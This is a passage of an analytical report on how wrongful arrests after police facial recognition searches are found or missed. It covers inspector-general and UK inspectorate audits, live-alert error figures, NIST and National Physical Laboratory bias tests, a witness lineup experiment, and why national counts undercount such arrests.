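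Companies and police departments select their facts too. The results of a Clearview search in an Ohio assault case included a photograph of the basketball player Michael Jordan and a cartoon of a Black man. Clearview's chief legal officer replied that the first two results showed the actual attacker, who later pleaded guilty. Both facts are true, but the first alone makes the software sound absurd, and a list of wrongful arrests would omit the second. The trade press has tended to blame the police. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* repeats the Post's department counts and blames lax investigation.

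News outlets often repeat the same total, which can make it look better supported than it is. Biometric Update also reported fifteen wrongful arrests when it covered Dillon's suit, but that matches the ACLU's figure and is not evidence of a separate count. The figure dates from June 2026, three months before the Florida Trib published Nick's story.

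## What audits, inspections and usage logs found

Reporters and lawyers usually start with an arrest and work back to the search behind it. An auditor can start with the searches, including those nobody has complained about. Police log many searches, and inspectors can often see files that reporters can't get. In principle, an auditor could follow every search to its outcome and count the innocent people police arrested. Recent reviews in New York, England and Wales looked mostly at whether police followed the rules, and published accounts of them don't include that count.

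### The second unit that searched for Trevis Williams

In August 2025, New York's Legal Aid Society, which defends people who can't afford a lawyer, asked the city's police inspector general to investigate the NYPD's facial recognition searches. The society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025) bases much of its argument on the arrest of Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the man police wanted.

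The detective in his case had sent surveillance video to the Facial Identification Section, the unit that normally runs searches for detectives. The unit found no match, which the detective recorded. A few hours later, she filed another report saying she was uploading a possible match from the same unit. But the department's case management records show that the match came from the Special Activities Unit in the Intelligence Division.

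The first unit's search did not harm Williams because it produced no suspect. An auditor who read only that unit's log would have seen that result and looked no further.

Legal Aid didn't know how the second unit had found a match. The unit's staff might have altered the picture, searched other photographs or used different software. Legal Aid had reason to believe that the unit sometimes searched a regional drug enforcement database, although NYPD policy restricts searches outside the department's own collection.

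The letter also describes a search by another city agency, the fire department. In June 2024, a fire marshal emailed an NYPD detective to say that he had run a photograph "through our facial" and that it had led to a recent high school graduate. A judge later wrote that the fire department had done "what the NYPD could not". The letter doesn't claim that the match was wrong. But a log of the NYPD's own searches probably wouldn't include this search, so an audit of that log would miss it.

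Legal Aid's lawyers are not neutral, since they defend people against the police and call the software biased, but their account of the two units is convincing because it rests on dated police records that the department could easily correct. They also had a client with evidence that he had been nowhere near the crime, which an auditor with only a search log would not have.

### What New York's watchdog reported

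The city's Department of Investigation, which includes the inspector general's office, published its report on November 17, 2026. A 2020 city law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, requires the NYPD to publish a policy for each surveillance technology and the inspector general to audit it every year. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, the NYPD largely complies with the law, but the inspectors found gaps in training, oversight and record keeping. The report includes Legal Aid's letter, and the NYPD said it was reviewing the report.

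To comply with this law, a police department mostly has to publish a policy with the required contents. It can do that and still arrest the wrong people, so a finding that it "largely complies" does not measure accuracy.

Accounts of the report also say that the NYPD ran about 26,000 searches in 2025 and that about a third of one group of searches had no supervisor's review, but they disagree about which group. CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software, published two of these accounts within a week. *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026), citing the local news site Patch, says the Intelligence Division ran all 26,000 searches. *Biometrics* (2026), citing the trade press, says the Facial Identification Section ran them and that the missing reviews were in the Intelligence Division.

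The second version fits better with Legal Aid's description of how the two units divide the work. But that post also says the Intelligence Division skipped about 8,700 reviews. That is a third of 26,000, so it would be right only if the division had run every search. If it ran fewer, the number of unreviewed searches could be much lower.

A match that is missing a review may still be correct, and reviewers can approve a false one. In Detroit, the false match to Porcha Woodruff passed two reviews.

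The number of skipped reviews is a poor measure of errors, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose examiners pick the wrong person 100 times, and a supervisor who reviews a wrong pick catches it half the time. If supervisors review every pick, 50 wrong ones reach detectives. If they skip a third of the reviews at random, about 67 do. Skipping reviews adds only about 17 errors, so a department that fixed everything the auditors had complained about would still send detectives 50 wrong picks.

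In one reported violation, investigators ran searches using publicly available photographs of high-profile people as stand-ins for suspects, which the department's policy forbids, according to CaraComp. Even a perfect algorithm can then find only people who look like the celebrity, who in turn only resembles the suspect. A supervisor who checks the result against the celebrity's photograph may see an excellent match even if the person found doesn't look much like the suspect.

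### Why the NYPD had no error count to audit

The inspector general's office published its first report under the law, the NYC Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act*, in 2022. The office reached almost the same conclusion as in 2026, that the NYPD's facial recognition policy largely complied, but said the policy gave minimal information about how police used the technology and shared its data.

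Biometric Update's *NYPD uses obtuse language to avoid revealing what surveillance biometrics it deploys* reports that the inspectors could not audit the search process at all because of the way different agencies made requests and the changes staff made to images before searching. The article also says that 83 percent of the department's surveillance policies used the same wording in their section on rules, so the inspectors could learn little from reading one policy about the technology it covered.

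Amnesty International says the NYPD stopped tracking the accuracy of its facial recognition searches in 2015, after finding that the error rate was too high. Amnesty bases this on more than 2,700 police documents that it obtained and analysed with the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a New York privacy group. Both groups want to ban the technology. If they have read the documents correctly, the high error rate is a good reason for the department to resume tracking.

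The NYPD says it revised its public policy in November 2023 to mention findings of "major improvements in the accuracy of the technology". General improvements in the technology do not show how often the department's own searches lead to the wrong person, which also depends on the pictures officers submit and the choices examiners make.

At a hearing in February 2025, council member Tiffany Cabán told the police that the usage statistics on their facial recognition web page were from 2019, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Clarification on facial recognition website and discussion of protocol breaches* (2025). Deputy Commissioner Gerber acknowledged that officers had not always followed department policies perfectly.

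Defence lawyers at Legal Aid in New York City have seen seven wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in five years, The Chief reports. The ACLU's list, the best-known national count, includes fifteen, but only one from New York, that of Trevis Williams. Legal Aid therefore appears to know of six people missing from that list. Outsiders can't check those cases as easily as the ACLU's, because Legal Aid's letter names only Williams.

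### An inspection of retrospective searches in England and Wales

The Home Office, the UK ministry responsible for policing, asked His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services to carry out an inspection, with support from the Forensic Science Regulator, after a laboratory test found bias in a search algorithm. The Home Office wrote in its *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* that the police were confident their training and procedures protected the public from this bias.

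The inspectorate published its findings on retrospective facial recognition (RFR) on November 11, 2026. It found that some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article. It also found that some investigators didn't always make enough further enquiries before acting on a possible match.

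These findings undermine the assurance that the Home Office had passed on. The inspectors said the algorithm was more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. A biased algorithm does less damage if a careful person checks every match, but someone who doesn't know that a check is necessary will carry its errors into the investigation.

In a small number of cases, officers relied on the search so heavily that it "led to inappropriate investigative action". This suggests that the inspectors followed at least some matches into the investigations, which is further than New York's report seems to have gone, based on accounts of it. But that phrase could mean an arrest or just a wasted visit, and the inspectors described wrongful arrest as a risk. Bot Mutiny's summary gives no number of wrongful arrests.

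Some users submitted blurred pictures, or pictures with several faces, for searches. Police had also kept custody photographs that they should have deleted. Anyone wrongly identified from one of those photographs has a particularly strong complaint.

Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch, a British privacy group, said police were not logging these searches, so people could become suspects without knowing why. If she is right, auditors can't sample the unlogged searches. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, welcomed the inspectorate's recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities" and said police were committed to using it responsibly.

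The inspectorate had itself urged forces in 2025 to "fully exploit" retrospective facial recognition and to compare available images with databases before closing any investigation, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. Wanting more searches is consistent with wanting better checks, but if forces increase searches faster than they improve checks, more possible matches will reach investigators who treat them as evidence.

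### What the data protection regulator looked for

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces UK data protection law, audited several police forces on its own initiative as part of its AI and biometrics strategy. At Leicestershire Police, it examined retrospective searches because the force was not using live facial recognition at the time, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

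On August 18, 2026, the ICO published its audit findings. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* describes compliance as mixed. Forces did better with live facial recognition than with retrospective searches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The ICO wanted clearer records of where images came from and whom police shared them with. It also asked forces to check that their systems were accurate and to reduce the risk of bias.

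A data protection audit examines whether an organisation handles personal information lawfully, which includes keeping it accurate, so the ICO has a reason to care about wrong matches. But a police force can satisfy an auditor that it has a procedure for checking accuracy even if nobody has checked whether last year's suspects were the right people.

Essex Police had identified possible risks to accuracy and possible bias in its live facial recognition before the ICO arrived. The force paused the system, and the ICO was still working with it on these issues in March 2026. Although no operator or software maker appears to have been the first to discover any of the known American wrongful arrests, Essex shows that an operator can look for errors and stop using a system before someone sues. However, Essex identified a risk, not a particular person it had wrongly stopped or arrested, and errors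 are easiest to see in live facial recognition.

### Why live systems produce better error figures

An officer checks each live alert on the spot, so the force can record with the alert whether the software was right. After a retrospective search, nobody has to tell the person who ran it the outcome.

Forces can therefore publish how many live alerts were wrong. The table gives figures from three places. The Western Australia figures come from a five-month police trial, which Bot Mutiny also describes, based on The Guardian's reporting. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* covers the Metropolitan Police pilot in Croydon, south London. The Holyhead figures are totals from the UK government's *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, which lists eighteen deployments there, some in February 2026.

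| Place | Faces scanned | Wrong alerts | Arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Australia | 1,380,882 | 9 | 122 |
| Croydon | Almost 500,000 | 1 | — |
| Holyhead | 10,264 | 0 | 3 (includes other disposals) |

Western Australia's figures work out to one wrong alert for every 153,000 faces. Civil Liberties Australia disputes how the police calculated their error rate. The rate depends heavily on what the number of wrong alerts is divided by. Dividing by faces gives a tiny number because almost no one who walks past a camera is on the watchlist.

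The share of alerts that are wrong is more useful to someone police have just stopped. If each of the 122 arrests followed a separate correct alert, there were at least 131 alerts, and at most 7 percent were wrong. The true share could be much lower, because police don't arrest everyone the software correctly recognises. At London's Metropolitan Police, about 0.5 percent of alerts in 2024–25 were wrong.

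The Croydon figure is the best of the three, but it comes from a police press release. Statewatch, a civil liberties group, noted that the force had not released its full evaluation and said there was no way to know whether the claim was true. The force replied that its annual report, due around October 2026, would include information on the pilot.

Holyhead recorded no wrong alerts, but it scanned too few faces for that to mean much. At Western Australia's rate, 10,264 faces would produce only about 0.07 wrong alerts. For each of two February deployments, the table lists an intervention and an arrest or other disposal, but no alerts. Officers may have stopped those people for another reason, or someone may have filled in the table wrongly. Readers can spot this discrepancy only because the government published the figures for each deployment separately.

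All of these figures depend on the officer reaching the right conclusion. If the officer accepts a wrong alert, the table lists it as correct. This should be less common than in retrospective searches, since the officer has the person and often their identity documents in front of them. It can still happen, as when a Reno officer took Jason Killinger's valid identification as evidence that he was using two names.

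Good figures from live facial recognition don't show that retrospective searches are safe either. The Holyhead watchlists contained between 1,942 and 6,535 people. If the software compared every face with every person on the watchlist, it made about 49 million comparisons across all eighteen deployments. The Police National Database has 16.5 million records, so just three retrospective searches of it involve about as many comparisons. Retrospective searches may also use much worse pictures and no threshold.

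According to POST, only 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using live facial recognition in March 2026, whereas forces across the UK run retrospective searches. The better error figures therefore cover live use, which is less widespread.

Some logs also show whom police choose to check. According to Bot Mutiny, people from ethnic minorities made up 24 percent of those whom South Wales Police officers selected for facial recognition checks in 2025, compared with about 7 percent of the local population. The figures cover checks on individuals, not scans of a whole crowd, and they don't show that any match was wrong. But if minorities are checked at more than three times their share of the population, they will also get more than their share of wrong matches, even from software that works equally well for everyone.

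### Detroit's shrinking log

Detroit police ran 136 facial recognition searches in 2021, 100 in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, according to Biometric Update, which draws on a local news report. Searches fell after 2023 partly because the department's 2024 settlement with Robert Williams restricted what police could do with a match, which made searches less useful.

Fewer searches mean fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, but the count doesn't show whether each remaining search is safer. Detroit now reserves the technology for serious crimes. Of the nine searches in 2025, three concerned murders and three concerned aggravated assaults. A mistake in a murder case could keep an innocent person in jail much longer than the 30 hours Williams was held over stolen watches.

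All nine requests and all 2025 searches that could have gone wrong were for Black men. The three people Detroit police are known to have arrested after a false match are also Black.

Detroit is unusual because outsiders can compare a known error with the number of searches police ran. The 100 searches in 2023 included the one that led police to Woodruff, so at least one in 100 led to a wrongful arrest that year. That isn't a fair measure of the department's error rate, because 2023 is singled out only because of her case. Police ran 273 searches in the four years with published figures, and hers is the only publicly known wrongful arrest that resulted, a rate of about 0.4 percent. The true rate could be higher, since other errors may never have come to light.

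Spending is a much worse guide to police use of facial recognition than the log. Detroit spent about $2.4 million on the technology between 2017 and 2022 and has spent nothing since, partly because it can use the Michigan State Police's system. Someone who looked for the technology in the city's recent budgets would conclude that police had stopped using it.

### Following a search to the end of the case

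To find wrongful arrests, an auditor has to establish, for each search in the log, whether police arrested the person, what prosecutors did and, if the case collapsed, why. The Washington Post came close to this in Miami, where it linked the police's search log to arrests and convictions. Detroit's settlement requires a similar review of old leads.

Taking a random sample of searches would be simpler, but it could easily miss the errors. Suppose a department runs 26,000 searches a year and one in 500 leads to a wrongful arrest, for a total of 52. An auditor who picks 300 searches at random and investigates each one perfectly has about a 55 percent chance of finding no wrongful arrests, and could then truthfully report that the sample contained none.

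Now suppose the department can link its searches to court outcomes, and finds that 600 searches led to arrests in cases that prosecutors later dropped, including the arrests of all 52 innocent people. An auditor who reads 50 of these 600 files should find about four wrongful arrests, and has about a 1 percent chance of finding none. These numbers are invented, but they show why linked records would help more than a larger sample of unlinked ones.

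The auditor would still have to read the files, because prosecutors also drop cases against guilty people when a witness refuses to testify, and the court record may give no reason. The dropped cases would not include those of innocent people who pleaded guilty, so the auditor would also need to look at convictions based mainly on the match and a lineup.

Police have the search log, while prosecutors and courts have the case outcomes, so joining the records takes cooperation between organisations that often don't share them. In New York, the log would also have to cover the Intelligence Division and searches by outside agencies. CaraComp reports nearly 100 approved requests in 2025 for US Customs and Border Protection to search photographs outside the NYPD's collection. If one of those searches misidentified someone, Customs and Border Protection would have the search record and New York's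 courts would have the case record.

If the authorities expunged a case before an audit, the auditor would find a search in the log with no arrest attached and would have no reason to think the search had gone wrong.

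## What laboratory tests and experiments could have shown in advance

Researchers in a laboratory can count a facial recognition system's mistakes before anyone is arrested, as long as the test resembles what police do. They choose the photographs, so they know who is in each one. Police who act on a match usually can't be certain who is in the picture, and neither can an auditor who reviews the match later.

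Some warnings came early. The experiment in which passport examiners were right only about 70 percent of the time dates from 2015, and researchers showed in 2018 that examiners make more mistakes with longer lists. Both findings, which Argueta and colleagues cite, came before the earliest case in the ACLU's count, the arrest of Nijeer Parks in February 2019. But the first experiment on how gallery size affects a witness came only in 2026.

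### What NIST measures

NIST, the US standards agency, runs the best-known tests. Companies submit their software, and NIST runs it on photographs the companies haven't seen. NIST counts how often the software misses people who are in the gallery, and how often it scores a wrong face above a threshold when the person isn't there.

NIST treats police investigations separately from automated uses such as boarding an aircraft. For investigations, it applies no threshold and measures how often the right face appears at or near the top of the list of candidates.

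The best algorithms rarely miss the right person in laboratory tests. In July 2024, software from the Japanese company NEC did so in 0.15 percent of searches at a fixed false positive rate, according to ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). The lead has since changed several times. In February 2026, QazSmartVision had the lowest miss rate in several categories, according to Biometric Update's *STCon edges in among established facial recognition accuracy leaders in NIST 1:N*. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it ranked first in every mugshot test, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry.

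A police department may have software much older than the latest versions. In NIST's tests of pairs of photographs, the share of true matches that algorithms rejected fell from 28 percent to less than 0.2 percent as developers submitted newer versions. NIST tells agencies to update their software regularly.

These figures mostly describe how well software finds people who are in the gallery. When the culprit isn't in the gallery, a search without a threshold still returns innocent people, and the investigative figures don't count them. A threshold reduces false matches but can't remove them all, because in a gallery of 12 million mugshots some pairs of different people score as high as true matches. Grother lists twins and siblings among the causes.

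Error rates also depend on the quality of the photographs. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) explains that its low error rates come from "mostly excellent" mugshots, taken of cooperative people with an attendant present. With poorer pictures, even the more accurate algorithms often had error rates above 20 percent, according to a 2024 NIST report quoted in *Written Statement of Katie Kinsey* (2024). Kinsey works at the Policing Project, a research centre at New York University.

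NIST's video tests come closer to police work. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best software of 2015 with the best of 2024 on the same footage. The miss rate fell from 35 to 5 percent for people in a concourse, from 26 to 1 percent in a public space, and from 62 to 20 percent in news footage of celebrities, whose heads were often turned. But the software could pick the best frames from a whole clip, whereas police often submit a single still, like the dark, blurred one in Robert Williams's case.

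None of these tests includes a department's own pictures, its examiners, a witness or a detective. NIST has studied how well people recognise faces, but its rankings compare only algorithms. Kinsey compares testing an algorithm alone to testing a racing car's engine without the car, the driver or the track. She told the US Commission on Civil Rights in March 2024 that no independent, public test had covered facial recognition as police use it in criminal investigations.

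### The test of Britain's police database

The Home Office went beyond general rankings and tested the software version its police were using. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports the results for Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, which searches the Police National Database. The Home Office published the results on December 4, 2025, and says police run about 25,000 such searches a month.

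The laboratory used pictures of 401 volunteers, recruited through acting agencies and the police cadets, and a gallery of about 180,000 custody photographs. It ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the gallery. With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of them.

The laboratory also ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery. At a threshold of 0.9, the software never returned a wrong person, but it missed about 8 percent of the people who were in it. At 0.7, it missed almost nobody, but it returned at least one innocent person in about a third of the searches for someone who was not in the gallery. The table shows how much this error varied with the person in the probe image.

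| Person in the probe image | Searches with a false positive, threshold 0.8 | Searches with a false positive, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.1% | 14.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 26.8% |
| Asian women | 3.0% | 48.0% |
| Asian men | 5.3% | 38.6% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 71.6% |
| Everyone | 2.7% | 32.6% |

The volunteers included only 60 Black women, so the 9.9 percent estimate is imprecise. Based on the laboratory's standard error, the true rate is probably between roughly 5 and 15 percent, but even 5 percent is far above the rate for Black men or for white people.

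The Home Office says that, at the threshold police use, the software finds the true match in over 99 percent of searches where the gallery contains one. It doesn't say what that threshold is. In the laboratory's results, only thresholds of about 0.8 or lower reach that hit rate, and the large differences between groups appear at those thresholds.

A false positive harms the person in the gallery, not the person in the probe image, though the two usually belong to the same demographic group. The laboratory therefore estimated who would be wrongly returned as the top candidate when the person searched for was not in the gallery, assuming the probe images had the same demographic mix as police arrests. Black women account for about 1 percent of those arrests but made up an estimated 9 percent of the false top candidates at a threshold of 0.7.

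Without a threshold, every search returned somebody, and Black women were 4 percent of those ranked first. At a threshold of 0.7, they were a larger share, but only 13 percent of searches returned anybody. Out of 100 searches, a Black woman would come first in about four without the threshold and in about one with it. A regulator who looked only at each group's share would prefer no threshold, even though that put more innocent Black women at the top of a list.

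The test used sharp, well-framed photographs with about 200 pixels between the eyes, so it couldn't show how the software performs on a poor security camera still. It also couldn't show how many false candidates would reach a detective, because the laboratory did not examine whether human operators would catch the errors.

Much of the bias was probably avoidable. Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and had reached 5.9 by the time of the report, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The company said its updates had significantly reduced bias. In NIST's tests, the false match rate for West African women aged 65 and over, the group with the most errors, fell from 1.9 percent for a 2018 version to 0.5 percent for one submitted in 2024.

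The results also reached the data protection regulator late. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report*, dated December 5, 2025, deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said her office had learned of the bias only the week before. She called the delay "disappointing" because the office had been in regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and she asked for urgent clarity.

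The laboratory's report is dated October 2025. By the time it came out, the Home Office had already bought a replacement algorithm and had it independently tested. The Home Office says police can use the replacement at settings with no significant difference between groups. So the laboratory's test detected the problem, and the Home Office acted on it. But the regulator didn't know about the problem, so it could not ask forces to take extra care in the meantime.

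The test could also have come sooner. Police upgraded the database's facial recognition in 2021, and the Home Office commissioned the test in the winter of 2023. If the 2021 upgrade installed version 5.5, police had used it for about two years before anyone ordered a test and about four years before the public saw the results.

### Blur, darkness and synthetic faces

*Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) tested facial recognition on pictures with the kinds of faults that police pictures often have. The study used computer-generated faces, which made it possible to worsen the same picture in small steps and turn a head without photographing anyone again.

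The researchers generated 50,000 faces and selected 167 of them as a gallery, matching the mix of race and sex to the US population. They then used ArcFace, a widely used open-source model, with a fixed threshold to search the gallery with 167 other pictures, 83 of people in the gallery and 84 of people who were not. In separate tests, they changed the contrast, brightness, blur, resolution or angle of the head. They repeated the procedure 256 times with new samples.

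As picture quality fell, the software missed more true matches, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives mostly became less common, and were most common when pictures were close to their original quality. The highest miss rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate. Black women had some of the highest rates of both kinds of error, and white men often had the fewest false positives. As quality fell, the gap between groups narrowed for false positives and widened for misses.

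The experiment suggests that a blurred picture is unlikely to lead to a wrongful arrest, but only if police use a threshold. A blurred face often resembled nobody closely enough to meet the threshold, so the software returned no match. Without a threshold, the same search would still produce a ranked list, but the right person would be missing from the top more often than with a clear picture, and police could pick someone innocent instead.

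Cuellar and colleagues point out that false positives were most common when the picture was clear, which is also when investigators are least likely to question a result.

They also argue that facial recognition is more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even in bad conditions. They cite false positive rates of 0.0001 percent for facial recognition, 0.1 percent for fingerprints and 1.01 percent for firearms. The facial recognition figure comes from NIST's tests of pairs of photographs. At that rate, a single search of 12 million photographs would produce about 12 false matches, so the comparison makes a police search look much safer than it is.

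The experiment's gallery was also tiny, and software labeled the faces by race and sex. Each test changed only one feature, although a real still may be dark, blurred and badly angled at once. Tests of this kind also don't cover the changes officers make to a picture before searching. Cuellar and colleagues cite an officer who pasted features from sharper photographs onto a suspect's face before running a search.

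### The lineup experiment

Argueta and colleagues tested a later step, in which police show a witness the person the software found. They recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame and used real police mugshots of adult Black men. They randomly chose eight of these men's mugshots to represent the culprits.

For each culprit, the researchers removed his own photographs from galleries of 500, 5,000 and about 24,000 images, then searched each gallery for the face most like his. Each search returned an innocent lookalike, as a police search would if the culprit had never been photographed. They put each lookalike in a lineup with the same five fillers, who resembled the culprit less closely.

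Each student studied a photograph of a culprit, then sorted eight more photographs into those that showed him and those that did not, and had to sort them all correctly before going on. After a one-minute break, the student looked at six lineup photographs one at a time and said whether each showed the culprit. Each student did this for six culprits. Some of the lineups included the real culprit.

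| Suspect in the lineup | Picked the culprit | Picked the lookalike | Picked a filler | Picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The culprit | 54.90% | — | 14.71% | 30.39% |
| Lookalike from 500 images | — | 8.17% | 32.21% | 59.62% |
| Lookalike from 5,000 images | — | 8.65% | 34.13% | 57.21% |
| Lookalike from about 24,000 images | — | 20.19% | 42.31% | 37.50% |

With the two smaller galleries, students picked the innocent lookalike about as often as any one filler. In the 500-image lineups, for example, the lookalike drew 8.17 percent of picks and the average filler drew 6.4 percent. With the largest gallery, students picked the lookalike 2.4 times as often as the average filler. They picked somebody in 62.5 percent of those lineups, not significantly different from the 69.6 percent when the culprit was present.

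The effect of gallery size on confidence is less clear. Students who picked someone rated their confidence at 6.18 out of 10 on average with the largest gallery, compared with 5.44 with the 5,000-image gallery and 5.80 with the 500-image one. Only the difference between the largest gallery and the 5,000-image gallery was statistically significant. These averages include students who picked a filler, so they don't measure confidence in the lookalike alone. Students were most confident, at 7.46, when the culprit was in the lineup, so confidence still gave some indication of whether the culprit was there.

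The main result also has limitations. The researchers tested the largest gallery in a second phase, after replacing two of the first six culprits, and took its images from a later version of the mugshot collection. Only six lookalikes came from that gallery, so one or two unusually close resemblances could account for much of the jump, even with 104 students taking part. All the men were Black, so the size of the effect might differ for other groups.

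The students also had an easier task than most witnesses. They studied the face calmly for up to five minutes and saw the lineup soon afterwards, while Michael Feldman had a brain injury when police showed him Christopher Gatlin's photograph months after the attack.

Police search far larger galleries than the experiment used. The search that led to Robert Williams could draw on about 49 million photographs, some 2,000 times as many as the experiment's largest gallery. Most would have shown people of a different sex or race from the thief, but even if only one in a hundred showed a plausible lookalike, that would leave 490,000, about 20 times as many as in the experiment's largest gallery.

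Argueta and colleagues expect the effect to be considerably stronger at that scale. A stronger effect is plausible, but its size is a guess, because the lookalike was picked about as often with 5,000 images as with 500, and three data points are too few to show where the rise would level off.

### How a lineup can seem to confirm a match

The experiment's numbers show how much a witness's pick is worth. A pick multiplies the odds that the suspect is the culprit by

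(chance that a witness picks the culprit) ÷ (chance that a witness picks this innocent suspect)

A witness is about 6.7 times as likely (54.9 ÷ 8.17) to pick the suspect if he is the culprit than if he is an innocent lookalike from the 500-image gallery. If the odds of his guilt were even before the lineup, the pick raises the probability to about 87 percent. For a lookalike from the largest gallery, the ratio is about 2.7 (54.9 ÷ 20.19), and the probability rises to about 73 percent. If police had only a one in five chance of having the right man before the lineup, a pick with the largest gallery would raise it to about 40 percent, and he would still more likely be innocent.

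A facial recognition match and a witness's identification both depend on how much the suspect looks like the culprit, so a detective who treats them as independent evidence will give the identification too much weight. Gary Wells, a psychologist at Iowa State University who studies mistaken identifications, made the same point to The Washington Post, according to Biometric Update.

A second witness doesn't solve the problem, as Jalil Richardson's case showed, because both will find the same lookalike convincing.

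Indiana's law, Senate Enrolled Act 141, addresses this by requiring other evidence before police hold the lineup. A phone record that places the suspect near the scene doesn't depend on what he looks like, and it would raise the odds that he is the culprit before the witness sees his face. Searching for such evidence may also turn up an alibi.

Argueta and colleagues name nine people whom police arrested after a witness wrongly picked them from a lineup, and think a law like this might have prevented many of the known wrongful arrests. That seems right for Robert Williams, since police had nothing else against him. But the part of the law they quote doesn't specify how strong the other evidence must be, so a detective might count something as weak as a similar build. The rule also covers only lineups, so it would not have helped Angela Lipps, in whose case a detective compared the pictures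 himself.

### Whether the software or the police failed

The trade press mostly blames the police. Biometric Update argues that the software is, if anything, "too good at its job", because it finds people who look like the suspect. The British test supports this, since the right person came first in nearly every search when he was in the database. Officers also had rules to treat a match as only a lead, but The Washington Post found that they often skipped basic checks such as asking for an alibi. The clearest example is Jason Vernau, an innocent man whom police arrested after the software matched him correctly.

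The software can contribute to a wrongful arrest even when it works as designed. A tip can also lead police to the wrong person, but the software searches millions of faces for the closest match, so an innocent person it selects is more likely to fool a witness. The people who are supposed to catch the error then have to reject a face that the software chose because it looks like the suspect's, and examiners do worse at this as the software improves. The British results also show that the risk is higher for some groups than others, even before any officer does anything careless.

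Kinsey complains that nobody has tested the software in realistic conditions, and she asks for tests of the software and its operators together. Biometric Update says her blame is misplaced, but her argument doesn't depend on the software being the weak part. The lineup experiment supports her approach, because an accurate search and an honest witness can together produce a wrong identification that a test of either one alone would not reveal.

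In the known American cases, a few minutes of ordinary police work would often have prevented the arrest. Careless policing therefore better explains why a false match led to jail, while the software better explains why police suspected that particular person, who in several cases lived hundreds of miles away. Anyone looking for more of these errors has to decide whether to examine the policing or the software.

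If the problem is police work, an auditor would search case files for arrests in which nobody checked the suspect's alibi or compared the suspect's height with the offender's. The software's maker could truthfully report that its product had worked as designed, and a better score in NIST's tests would not show that wrongful arrests had become less likely.

Some errors caused by the software can be found without opening a case file. A department could run its old probe images through a newer algorithm and review every case where the top match is now a different person. This requires having kept the images. The FBI, for example, does not keep them from searches it runs for other agencies.

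Software can also look for signs that the culprit isn't in the gallery. If the top-ranked match is right, the gallery's other photographs of that person should rank high as well. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025), Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues trained a program to judge from those ranks whether the person in the probe image was in the gallery. They found the approach workable with four face matchers, including on blurred and low-resolution pictures, and about equally accurate across demographic groups.

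Robert Williams's newer licence photograph apparently did not come up as a likely match, which is the kind of sign this method uses. The method doesn't work when the gallery has only one picture of someone.

To test the software and the examiners together, a department could mix test searches in with the real ones. It would submit security camera stills of volunteers who are not in the gallery, without telling the examiners which searches were tests, and count how often they named a suspect. If they named nobody in 100 such searches, the department could be about 95 percent confident that the true rate of false identifications in such searches was below 3 percent. A rate near that limit would still mean up to 30 innocent people named for every 1,000 searches for someone who isn't in the gallery.

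Volunteers could also stand in for witnesses, as the students did at Notre Dame. The detective's part is harder to test, because a department can't let officers pursue an innocent person just to see whether they check his alibi before arresting him.

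## How many cases are missed, and what reporting duties change

Nobody knows how many people American police have wrongly arrested after a facial recognition search. The ACLU's count of fifteen is a lower bound, because it excludes any hidden cases. When the ACLU of Maryland publicised Kimberlee Williams's arrest in April 2026, it said there was "no telling how many more" people had gone through the same thing.

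Lawyers at New York's Legal Aid Society have seen seven wrongful facial recognition arrests in five years, and the ACLU's list appears to include only one of them, Trevis Williams's. If the list included one in seven cases everywhere, the national total would be about 105. But with a sample of only seven, the list's true share could statistically be anywhere from under 1 percent to 58 percent, which would put the total between about 26 and more than 4,000. Legal Aid may also count cases that the ACLU would leave out.

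### The steps between an arrest and a database

Incident databases collect public reports of harm involving AI, mostly from the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters a case must pass to get into one, and a wrongful arrest can be excluded at any of them.

The first filter is detection, meaning someone must be able to see the harm. The Washington Post found four people whom police in Florence, Kentucky, had arrested after uncorroborated facial recognition matches. One of them pleaded guilty. If that person was innocent, the arrest was probably never recognized as wrongful.

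The next filter is attribution, when someone recognises the harm as an AI failure. Kimberlee Williams's arrest was recognised as one only years after she left jail, when she learned of the facial recognition search.

For a case to be found, a record of it must also exist and survive. The authorities wiped Robert Dillon's record after dropping the charges, according to WUSF's *How an AI facial recognition tool led to a Florida man's wrongful* (2026).

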